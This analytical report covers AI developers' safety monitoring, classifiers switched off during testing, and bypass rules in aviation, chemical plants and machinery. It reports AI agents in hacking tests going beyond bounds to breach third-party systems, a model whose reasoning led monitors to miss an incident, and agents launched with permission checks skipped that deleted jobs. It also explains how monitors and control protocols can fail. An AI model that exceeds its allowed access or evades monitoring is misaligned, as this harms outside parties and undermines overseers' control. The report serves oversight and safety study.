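A safeguard's effect on a test score depends partly on how testers set it up. A classifier that blocks every attack makes the test useless, but the same classifier doesn't change the score if it only records attacks. A monitor can affect the score if it ends a run by mistake, but not if it ends a run in which the agent is stealing the answer from a third party, because a stolen answer is little evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure.

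Monitoring can even make a score more accurate. OpenAI's scoring software accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it. If the agents had detected this, they could have passed tasks they couldn't solve, and OpenAI would have overestimated their ability to build exploits. Someone reading the agents' reasoning could have excluded those results.

Irregular's practical objection is that logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and existing monitors flag most of the attacks that the agents are supposed to carry out. Out-of-bounds runs are also so rare that even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. But these don't change the score if the monitor only alerts staff. If the monitor ends every flagged run and each counts as a failure, a false alarm rate of 1% lowers a score of 50% to about 49.5%, provided the false alarms fall evenly on successful and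 failed runs. They might fall more often on successful runs, since a successful attack looks more alarming than a failed one.

Testers can reduce the problem by telling the monitor what the exercise permits. In a sealed test, any contact with the internet is a violation, so software can detect it without judging the agent's intentions. Tests with open internet access, such as AISI's, are harder to monitor because the monitor has to distinguish an agent downloading a permitted tool from one attacking a third party's system.

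OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic's experience shows the risk of relying on reasoning alone. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old transcripts, those that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

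OpenAI received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but its staff let the run continue. A page on July 10 would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently. According to OpenAI's safety overview of Astra, the company has since introduced rules on when to pause a run and begun monitoring all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning.

The technical report's only explanation for the gap in monitoring is that OpenAI had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, but OpenAI doesn't say that it left these tests unmonitored to save either. Anthropic had a similar gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's security work in the spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic monitored some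 high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies seem to have assumed that test environments were safe, rather than decided that monitoring would lower the scores.

### Would a system prompt spoil the test?

The system prompt is harder to classify. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside their task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler prompt used in testing.

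That is a large effect for something as easy to add as written instructions, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says only that the rate "can" drop this far. It also changed the prompt and the harness together, so the instructions may explain only part of the drop. Even a few agents can do a lot of damage if they find a way out and tell the others.

Whether OpenAI could have used these settings in July depends on how they affect legitimate solutions. The prompt for Codex, its coding product, encourages a model to stay within bounds and to prevent harmful actions. The instruction to stay within bounds shouldn't stop an agent from attacking its assigned target, but the instruction to prevent harmful actions might, because building an exploit can look harmful. OpenAI's technical report gives no solve rate under the production settings, so the hundredfold figure doesn't establish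 whether they were usable in July.

A fair comparison would count honest solutions separately from those obtained by cheating. Suppose agents with the simple prompt solve 400 tasks honestly and cheat on 30, for a score of 430. If agents with the production prompt solve the same 400 and don't cheat, the score falls by 30 but measures their ability more accurately. If they solve only 250 because they are reluctant to attack anything, the score understates their ability, just as it would if they had refused the tasks.

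Until somebody runs that comparison, testers have much more reason to leave out the full production prompt than to leave out a sentence listing which systems are off limits. Anthropic now asks outside organizations testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to include such limits in every prompt. It wants them written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the internet is unavailable. If such a claim is false, as it was at Irregular, the model may treat a real company as part of the game.

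Some evidence suggests that explicit limits work. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The clues had less effect on Mythos 5. AISI's prompt listed forbidden systems, but agents still went beyond the exercise in ten runs. Clear limits are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but they can't replace a sealed network or a person able to stop the run.

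### Why testers still remove safeguards

AISI published the results of another safeguards-off test on December 1. The target was Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best result had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

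According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated \$50 in computing. Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but that would still be a large change from a model that always failed.

With safeguards on, the test could have missed this change because the newer models refuse more often. The result gave defenders a reason to prepare before attackers obtained a similar model without safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

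The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a company. Zero Energy had no security team trying to stop the intruder, and a mistake in its setup gave the models an advantage. The test is also a simulation, while OpenAI's definition of Critical refers partly to hardened systems in the real world. But it is much closer to that definition than a test in which the model refuses the task.

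AI models that are better at hacking are also harder to contain. GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy, but in July its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using an exploit that another model's agents had developed. Anyone testing the Astra models with safeguards off has to assume that the models can attack the sandbox as well as the target inside it.

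## Incident report: an exemption at Anthropic that switched off a filter and its log

Anthropic ran a great deal of traffic without the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and didn't notice for eleven months. It disclosed this on August 14 in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose. This traffic was separate from the hacking tests that AI companies ran without classifiers in 2026, when their staff knew the classifiers were off.

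The traffic came from human-feedback platforms, where people working for outside vendors talk to AI models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

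In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which is still on the web page for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said it would vet outside partners before adjusting their safeguards, and that the vetting would act as a "compensating control" to protect the public. On the feedback platforms, the vendors did the vetting. Anthropic now says many of them could not have screened out even the less demanding kind of attacker it plans for, someone trying to make an already known weapon. It adds in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

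### One setting for blocking and recording

When a classifier of this kind detects a dangerous exchange, it normally blocks the exchange and records the detection for review. Anthropic had a software flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the recording. The flag also applied to the vendors' traffic.

Neither The Next Web nor a security blog's detailed reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives a performance reason for the exemption. One possible reason for the internal setting is that red-teamers learn little about how the model itself behaves if a classifier steps in first. But that wouldn't explain the missing log, since recording an exchange doesn't change the model's answer.

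The case shows how long a safeguard can stay off when nothing reveals that it is off, but it can't support the claim that pressure for better numbers leads companies to drop safeguards. Anthropic did announce a different change in August, when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. It said the purpose was to block fewer harmless requests, so outsiders could argue about whether the tradeoff was a good one.

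### Why an empty log looked normal

If a filter flags nothing, either nobody has asked for anything dangerous or the filter isn't working. False alarms could have helped to tell which, because a working filter would have produced some even if every request was harmless. At the redesigned classifiers' 0.05% rate of wrongful refusals, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 false alarms, or roughly 200 a day. Feedback workers don't ask the same things as ordinary users, so the true figure might have been several times higher or lower.

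Somebody would have had to look at the alert count for the feedback platforms alone to notice this, because their missing alerts would hardly show in a company-wide total. The classifiers had also never run there, so the count had been zero from the first day, and there was no sudden drop that might have prompted a question.

A more direct check is to test every route to the model with a request that the filter should block, and confirm that the filter blocks it and the log records it. After the Guam crash, the FAA used test flights to check its low-altitude warning in much the same way.

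The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic discovered the gap. It describes an outside tip in April 2026, but that was about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was also running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

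### Bypasses with and without a record

Most of the bypasses in other industries left visible signs. Hospital software logs overridden medication alerts, and on Deepwater Horizon a detector's alert still appeared on the control panel. The flag at Anthropic removed the alerts, so a reviewer who opened the log would have found nothing wrong. Switching off the classifier could not have emptied a separate list of bypasses, like the ones chemical plants keep.

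Anthropic kept the raw conversations from this incident, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a case with less evidence. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, using Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people discovered the incident. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only the jobs it had started and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

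Partial monitoring lies between these cases and a full log. Anthropic's automated monitors read 25% of the more consequential actions by its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, it would take about 1,500 bad transcripts for the monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one, which makes it a poor way to catch a rare event as it happens. But if the company keeps the transcripts, it can search all of them later, as it did with the feedback platforms.

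### What the later search could miss

Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and The Next Web breaks these down by source.

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
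| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence against crude, widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Suppose ten dangerous conversations took place and Sonnet 5 had an 80% chance of flagging each. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. But somebody who knew how to disguise a request would presumably disguise all ten. Reading only the human side of a conversation could also mean missing an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. Anthropic could estimate the miss rate by running Sonnet 5 on red-team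 conversations known to contain harmful requests and counting how many it missed.

Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts is reasonable because red-teamers are paid to ask for terrible things, but Anthropic suggests in a footnote that an attacker could use a red-teaming job as cover. If ten of the 378 had come from someone who really wanted a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reader who opened one might not recognize it, because a sincere request can have the same wording as a good imitation. Telling them apart would require knowing who the worker was and what the vendor had assigned that day.

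The shortness of the conversations offers limited reassurance. The argument is that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes sustained contact over weeks, but a feedback worker could have had that contact in dozens of short conversations. Anthropic itself argues for keeping data for 30 days from customers who use its most capable models, because the separate steps of a weapons project may look harmless until someone sees them together. A search that scores each transcript by itself can miss such a project, so it would help to group the transcripts by worker.

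The two accounts also differ slightly on what the search covered. It was every human turn according to The Next Web, and retained transcripts according to the security blog. These are the same only if Anthropic had deleted no transcripts. If it had kept the conversations for just 30 days, a search in April would have covered less than a tenth of the eleven months.

Anthropic has missed something in this way before, when its first search of hacking-test transcripts overlooked one incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the relevant transcripts only while assembling files for METR. A wider search then found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

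### Correcting the February report

Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off on the platforms. The report assessed, among other things, how easily attackers could find "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards. About 50,000 people on the platforms had no classifiers to get past, but Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

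Anthropic has therefore revised its February assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, and now says the risk from its models was low rather than very low. In the same August report, it separately raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, also from very low to low. It made that change because of the incidents in hacking tests, though it said its own arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

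The February mistake was an incomplete list of places to look. A report can correctly assess every classifier on its list and still be wrong about the company's total risk if the list omits a route. Measuring the listed routes more carefully would not have exposed the error.

Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there is now a greater likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". The reasoning is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the discovery there was a 10% chance that the company was bad at catching such gaps, and that a bad company has a 50% chance of a gap on any given platform, against 5% for a good one. The chance of a gap on a particular platform is then 9.5%. Finding one gap raises the chance that the company is bad at catching them to about 53%, and the chance of a gap on a second, unchecked platform to about 29%. Any similar set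 of numbers would move the estimate in the same direction. A thorough check of the remaining platforms could bring it back down.

The incident doesn't show that Anthropic is worse at this than its competitors. Anthropic disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi was moderately encouraged, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them. His judgement assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. He is less persuaded by the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, because Anthropic overlooked the hacking-test incidents until OpenAI's troubles led it to search.

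### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, not the one on biological weapons, but its findings still bear on how far a reader can trust a company's published account of its own safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

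They had read the internal version, and some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold some of this material, because a description of how to evade a monitor could help people or models do so, but the omissions make the public version too favourable. Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the same section. The model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which it judged among the most informative about alignment, when a more abstract account could have been published.

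Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it. This matters less because the review is critical. It would be a serious worry if the review were favorable, since readers wouldn't see any critical reviews that Anthropic had vetoed. METR also says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of the review's conclusions changed before publication.

The more important limit is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, in a review they call relatively lightweight. A reviewer who had done the same in February could not have learned that the biological classifiers were off on the feedback platforms, because Anthropic had left those platforms out of its analysis. The reviewer would have needed access to the systems or their raw data.

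METR has since had more access, though for a different risk. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the risk report. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

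Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. A reviewer of the biological classifiers would be most useful if allowed to send test requests through every platform, including any that Anthropic had forgotten to list.

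## Bypass rules in aviation, chemical plants and machinery

At Guam, FAA staff inhibited most of a warning system under an undocumented agreement. The change was meant to be temporary but lasted two and a half years. The FAA holds airlines to much stricter rules. An airline may fly a plane with a broken landing light only if the light is on an approved list, and then only by day and for a limited time. Chemical plants have similar rules for working without a safeguard, and machinery makers have a standard meant to stop people from wanting to bypass safeguards.

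### Aircraft: what may be broken, and for how long

Everything on an airliner that affects its airworthiness must work before take-off unless it appears on the airline's minimum equipment list. According to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), such lists exist because not every flight needs all the equipment on board. For example, a plane that will stay out of icing conditions can fly without its de-icing equipment.

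For each type of aircraft, FAA inspectors and other specialists develop a master list of faults the aircraft may fly with, based on the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and an FAA inspector has to approve it. Staff at the gate therefore don't have to decide, with passengers waiting, whether a type of fault is acceptable in principle.

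Every item has a repair category, which sets a deadline. The day on which someone records the fault doesn't count.

| Category | Time allowed | Deadline for a fault recorded on January 26 | Can the airline extend it by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set item by item, for example in days, flights or hours | Varies | No |
| B | 3 days | End of January 29 | Once |
| C | 10 days | End of February 5 | Once |
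| D | 120 days | End of May 26 in an ordinary year | No |

The extension can't be longer than the original period, and the airline should notify the FAA within 24 hours of granting it. Any further extension needs the FAA's agreement, and the agency can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

Many entries also come with conditions. Mechanics may have to lock a valve shut before the flight, or the crew may have to stay below a certain altitude. The conditions must be specific. The FAA won't approve wording such as "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", but it accepts a rule that a plane with broken distance-measuring equipment must stay below about 24,000 feet. The flight's release papers should mention the fault so that the crew and dispatcher can plan for it.

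Two faults that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. An airline that wants to add an item to the master list should therefore describe the next most critical failure and how the missing item would affect the crew's workload. Supervisors also have to review how many outstanding repairs each aircraft has and why any are late.

Most of these faults are breakdowns rather than deliberate bypasses, but an airline that postpones a repair to keep a plane flying makes much the same trade-off as a company that switches off a working safety device.

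### Chemical plants: a review before the change

US plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals have to review changes to their equipment and procedures before making them, a practice called management of change. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires written procedures for this in regulation 29 CFR 1910.119(l). Before any change, the plant has to address:

- the technical basis for the change
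- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorization it requires.

The exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve with the same specification as the old one. A parallel environmental rule, which the J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces, has the same five points.

The regulation requires the plant to consider how long a temporary change should last but sets no maximum. A manager could write "until the next shutdown" and leave an alarm off for a year. The employer also decides who can authorize a change, so the approver may be the person under the most pressure to keep the plant running.

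Many of these plants have an automatic shutdown system, which uses sensors, a controller and valves to stop the process if, say, the pressure gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass part of it to test or repair a sensor without stopping production. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes a clause of IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, that requires "compensating measures that ensure continued safety" during a bypass and limits on its duration. The engineering website Instrumentation Tools quotes another clause, under which every bypass needs authorization and indication (a visible sign, such as a light or an alarm in the control room), and the plant must log its status.

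The engineer Marszal says in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, "You cannot leave a device in bypass forever." The acceptable duration depends on the plant. Instrumentation Tools gives a maximum of 14 days for bypassing protective instruments in a plant's ordinary control system, and recommends a key lock or password on bypass switches.

### Machines: removing the reason for a bypass

Paperwork can control a bypass only if people ask before they make one, and a machine operator with a roll of tape can bypass a safety device without asking anyone.

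Many machines have an interlock that stops them when someone opens the guard. In one common design, a metal tongue on the guard door slides into a switch as the door closes. An operator can unscrew the tongue or get a spare, leave it in the switch, and run the machine with the door open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the second edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119, covers bypasses that designers can reasonably foresee, including those made with screws, coins, adhesive tape, string and spare keys.

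Designers can make this harder by hiding the switch, fixing the tongue permanently, or coding it so that an ordinary spare won't fit. The standard's highest level of coding has more than 1,000 variants. Görnemann (2016) explains in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* that, under the 2013 edition, designers first apply basic measures like secure fastening, then assess how much people would gain from a bypass and add stronger measures if necessary. The relevant chapter of that edition is about minimizing "defeat possibilities". In the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the chapter is called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

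The method for assessing motivation comes from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. It is a table with a row for every task people do on the machine, including setup, cleaning and fault-finding. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes how to fill it in for one safeguard at a time. The assessor asks someone who knows the machine what advantage bypassing the safeguard would bring for each task, such as faster work or a better view. Each advantage scores 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear.

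The incentive for a task is low if every score is 0, and present if there is at least one plus. It is high if nobody can do the task without a bypass, or if people do it in an operating mode not meant for it. A milling machine with an interlocked door might come out like this:

| Task | Possible without a bypass? | Advantage of a bypass | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Yes | 0 | Low |
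| Clearing metal chips | Yes | + (faster) | Present |
| Aligning the tool | No, the operator can't see it | Not scored | High |

The safeguard's overall score is its worst individual score, which in this case is high. DGUV forbids averaging the scores because an operator who tapes down the switch to align a tool may leave the tape on during production. A machine with a high score can't legally carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

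The designer of this machine could add a set-up mode in which the tool moves slowly while the door is open. This is an official bypass, with the slow speed replacing the door as protection. If people often have to reach in, a light curtain, which stops the machine when a hand breaks a beam, may suit them better than a door.

The matrix can't predict whether anyone will bypass a guard, since that also depends on the people and the company. It also treats slight and large advantages alike, so it identifies the tasks that need attention but doesn't rank them. Its main strength is that it makes designers consider the awkward jobs, which they can do before the machine is built. DGUV offers a free web version, *MaSeM*, that also covers machines with several safeguards.

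### One bypass from request to restoration

In a hypothetical plant, a switch closes the feed valve of a solvent tank when the tank is nearly full. On Monday the switch stops production for the third time in a week, although the tank is half empty. The shift supervisor asks to bypass the switch for three days, until a replacement arrives, citing the false alarms.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every two years without its safety switch, and the switch fails one time in 100. The plant can then normally expect one spill in 200 years. If the switch is bypassed for three days, the chance of a spill during that time is about 1 in 240. An engineer reviewing the risk suggests posting a worker to watch the level and close the valve by hand. If the worker would prevent nine spills in ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,400, which is the risk the plant accepts in an ordinary month. If the bypass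 lasted a year with a worker posted throughout, the chance would be about 1 in 20.

The worker needs a gauge that doesn't rely on the faulty switch, because otherwise both could be wrong at the same time. The engineer also checks the log for other bypasses and finds that the tank's overflow alarm is off for maintenance. Someone has to turn the alarm back on first, or the estimate will be invalid.

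At this plant, the safety manager approves bypass requests. The production manager isn't allowed to, because her bonus depends on output. The plant set this rule itself, since OSHA lets employers choose the approver. In aviation, an FAA inspector has to approve the minimum equipment list itself.

An operator then turns a key to start the bypass. A light comes on in the control room, the log records the time, and each new shift reads the entry. The log runs on a separate system so that nobody can switch off the safeguard and its record together. With Anthropic's classifiers, both were switched off together.

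The bypass expires on Thursday. If the new switch hasn't arrived by then, the plant has to stop filling the tank or justify the bypass again to someone more senior. If it has, a technician installs it, removes the bypass, and simulates a full tank to see whether the valve closes, because an unlit bypass light wouldn't prove that. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, recommends a similar final step for machines. After maintenance, the service technician and the operator go through a checklist together and countersign it, and the technician makes sure that every guard works, including those that nobody removed.

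### Whether the rules work

About half the bypassed machines that the German insurers examined for their 2006 study carried a CE mark, so the mark doesn't guarantee that people can use a machine without a bypass. But the figure doesn't show that the mark is useless, because the bypass rate also depends on how many machines have the mark. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machines are bypassed, and 100 of the 200 have the mark. If 500 of the 1,000 have it, the bypass rate is 20% with or without a mark. If 800 have it, the rate is 12.5% for marked machines and 50% for the others.

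It is also unclear whether bypassing has become less common. Since 2006, lawmakers and standards bodies have put more duties on manufacturers and employers, and in the insurers' latest survey 57.3% of respondents thought bypassing had declined over ten years, while 18.5% thought it had increased. However, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the share of bypassed machines in wood and metal companies as 39.6%, while the German original, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives it as 29.6%. One of these is presumably a misprint. Only the lower figure would suggest an improvement on the 37% found in the 2006 study, though that was a share of safeguards rather than machines.

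In the survey, 21.3% of respondents said a machine manufacturer's staff had bypassed a safeguard at a company the respondent worked for or supervised. A few said a machine had arrived with parts for bypassing its safeguards.

Management seems to make a large difference. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a bypass at companies where a superior had known of one, compared with 22.9% where no superior had. According to DGUV, bypassing had caused accidents at 36.8% of the companies where a superior had known and 17.9% of the others. Tolerant managers may cause accidents, but an accident can also reveal that a manager knew. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports that the UK's safety regulator has a similar impression, that bypassing often recurs in the same organizations. Managers are sometimes fined personally, as people in maintenance and production management were in a German case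 described in a DGUV information sheet.

A bypass log can't show how common bypasses are in aircraft and chemical plants, because it leaves out the ones nobody reported. An FAA notice from May 2022 addresses misapplication of the agency's policy on equipment lists, including cases involving items whose absence nobody had evaluated when the FAA certified the aircraft or a later modification. The FAA (2022) evidently thought the problem needed attention, but the notice doesn't show how common it was.

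Protection can fail even when a bypass is recorded. The inspectors' report at Guam, a panel on Deepwater Horizon and the screens in the Boston hospital all showed that a safeguard was off, but nobody acted on the information.

### Cost, extensions and box-ticking

A good bypass rule costs money. The imaginary plant has to pay someone to watch a tank day and night, and an engineer to write the review. But the alternative is often a complete stop. Minimum equipment lists save airlines money because, without one, a single broken item that the rules require would ground the plane. An expensive substitute also gives the plant a reason to finish the repair, whereas a bypass that costs nothing, like the one on Deepwater Horizon's control panel, can last for years.

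The objection is stronger for small firms. In the German survey, respondents from companies with fewer than 50 workers estimated that 37.1% of machines had a bypassed guard, compared with 23.1% at large companies. Only 34% of the small companies considered the problem when buying machines, compared with 65.2% of the large ones. A workshop with six employees is unlikely to have a safety engineer who can review a bypass the same day. It would probably gain more from a machine whose guards nobody needs to bypass. Most of the work would then fall to the manufacturer.

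Slow approval can lead people to bypass safety features without permission. If approval takes four hours and taping over a switch takes ten seconds, some people will use tape. A list of bypasses approved in advance shortens the wait. Machines can also detect some tampering. If a door has to open every time a worker loads a new part, but its switch has registered closed for fifty parts in a row, the control system can detect the fault.

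Managers may also extend bypasses routinely. In the tank example, a three-day bypass renewed all year carries the 1-in-20 risk, even though each form lists a risk of 1 in 2,400. The aviation rules handle this best, by allowing one extension and then requiring the airline to go to the regulator. But a poor repair that lasts only a day can still reset the deadline, because the next fault starts a new one. Supervisors therefore need to check the log for items that keep reappearing, as well as for late repairs.

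Box-ticking is the hardest problem, because a form can be fully filled in and still be wrong. The FAA's ban on vague conditions helps, since a limit such as "below 24,000 feet" is easier to check than an instruction to take "appropriate care". Unannounced tests help more. Suppose a plant has 1,000 safeguards and its log lists ten bypasses. An inspector tests 100 safeguards at random and finds four switched off, only one of which is in the log. Three unlogged bypasses in 100 suggests about 30 in the whole plant. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows that the log is badly incomplete.

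### Features of a sound bypass rule

All four systems make somebody consider, before the work starts, how people will do it without the safeguard. They differ on the rest. ISO 14119 is about design and doesn't set repair deadlines, for example, and only the aviation rules put a regulator in charge of repeated extensions. Their best features fit together into a rule that other fields could use:

1. List what people may bypass and under which conditions. Everything else stays on.
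2. Find out why they want the bypass, and remove the reason if possible.
3. Write down the risk beforehand, taking into account any other safeguards that are already off.
4. Provide a substitute that won't fail for the same reason as the original.
5. Get approval from someone whose pay and targets don't depend on output.
6. Make the bypass visible to everyone who relies on the safeguard, and keep the log on a separate system.
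7. Set an expiry date, or a number of flights or uses if that measures the danger better. Allow one short extension, and send any further request to an outsider.
8. Test the safeguard after restoring it, and test others at random to find bypasses that nobody logged.

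## Rules for AI developers and test vehicles

Although an airline is supposed to tell the FAA within 24 hours when it extends a repair deadline, no rule required Uber to tell anyone that its test cars switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Since then, regulators, lawmakers and AI companies have written or proposed many rules, but most cover general plans, published reports and accidents, and few apply when somebody turns off a particular safeguard.

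### Test vehicles since Tempe

The NTSB can't make rules, so in 2019 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads. NHTSA would then evaluate whether the company had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of its operators. The NTSB also wanted Arizona and other states to require a plan from each company for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before granting a permit.

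Sumwalt (2019), the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. Arizona was one of the 29 that did, so having rules was weak evidence of their quality.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments compulsory. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information, and that voluntary publication was the best and quickest way to transparency. It asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable. NHTSA's concern about evaluation was reasonable, and Sumwalt acknowledged that a "vision test" for driving software would be hard to design, but a regulator doesn't need such a test to ask whether a car's factory braking system is switched on.

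NHTSA's voluntary guidance covers 12 subjects, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and what a car does after a crash. Disabled factory equipment is not one of them, so a company could write about all 12 without mentioning it.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB still faulted the state for failing to create a proper approval process in the following 20 months. Arizona passed a law on automated vehicles in 2021, but its main written declarations apply to cars with no human driver, and Uber's car had an operator in the driver's seat.

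The main federal reporting rule is an order, issued by NHTSA in 2021 and amended in 2025, that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Because the order covers only crashes, a car with its factory automatic emergency braking turned off could drive for years without triggering a report. California requires testing permits and has made companies count how often operators take over from the automated system. Such a count would have shown Uber's poor record, but not its decision to suppress hard braking.

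Federal law also forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. In 2018 no standard required automatic emergency braking. NHTSA adopted one in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most new cars, so the ban wouldn't necessarily cover a test car's automatic braking today.

None of these duties would reliably have revealed Uber's decision before the crash, but the NTSB's proposed permit review probably would have. An expert reviewing a plan for handling inattentive operators would want to know what stops the car when the operator looks away. Uber would have had to describe its one-second delay or leave it out of a document submitted to the state.

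### OpenAI's rules since the Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

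OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. In November the company published a broader overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the overview, OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops the work if its monitors detect that a model has got online. Once someone orders a stop, research systems should halt the model's output within 35 seconds.

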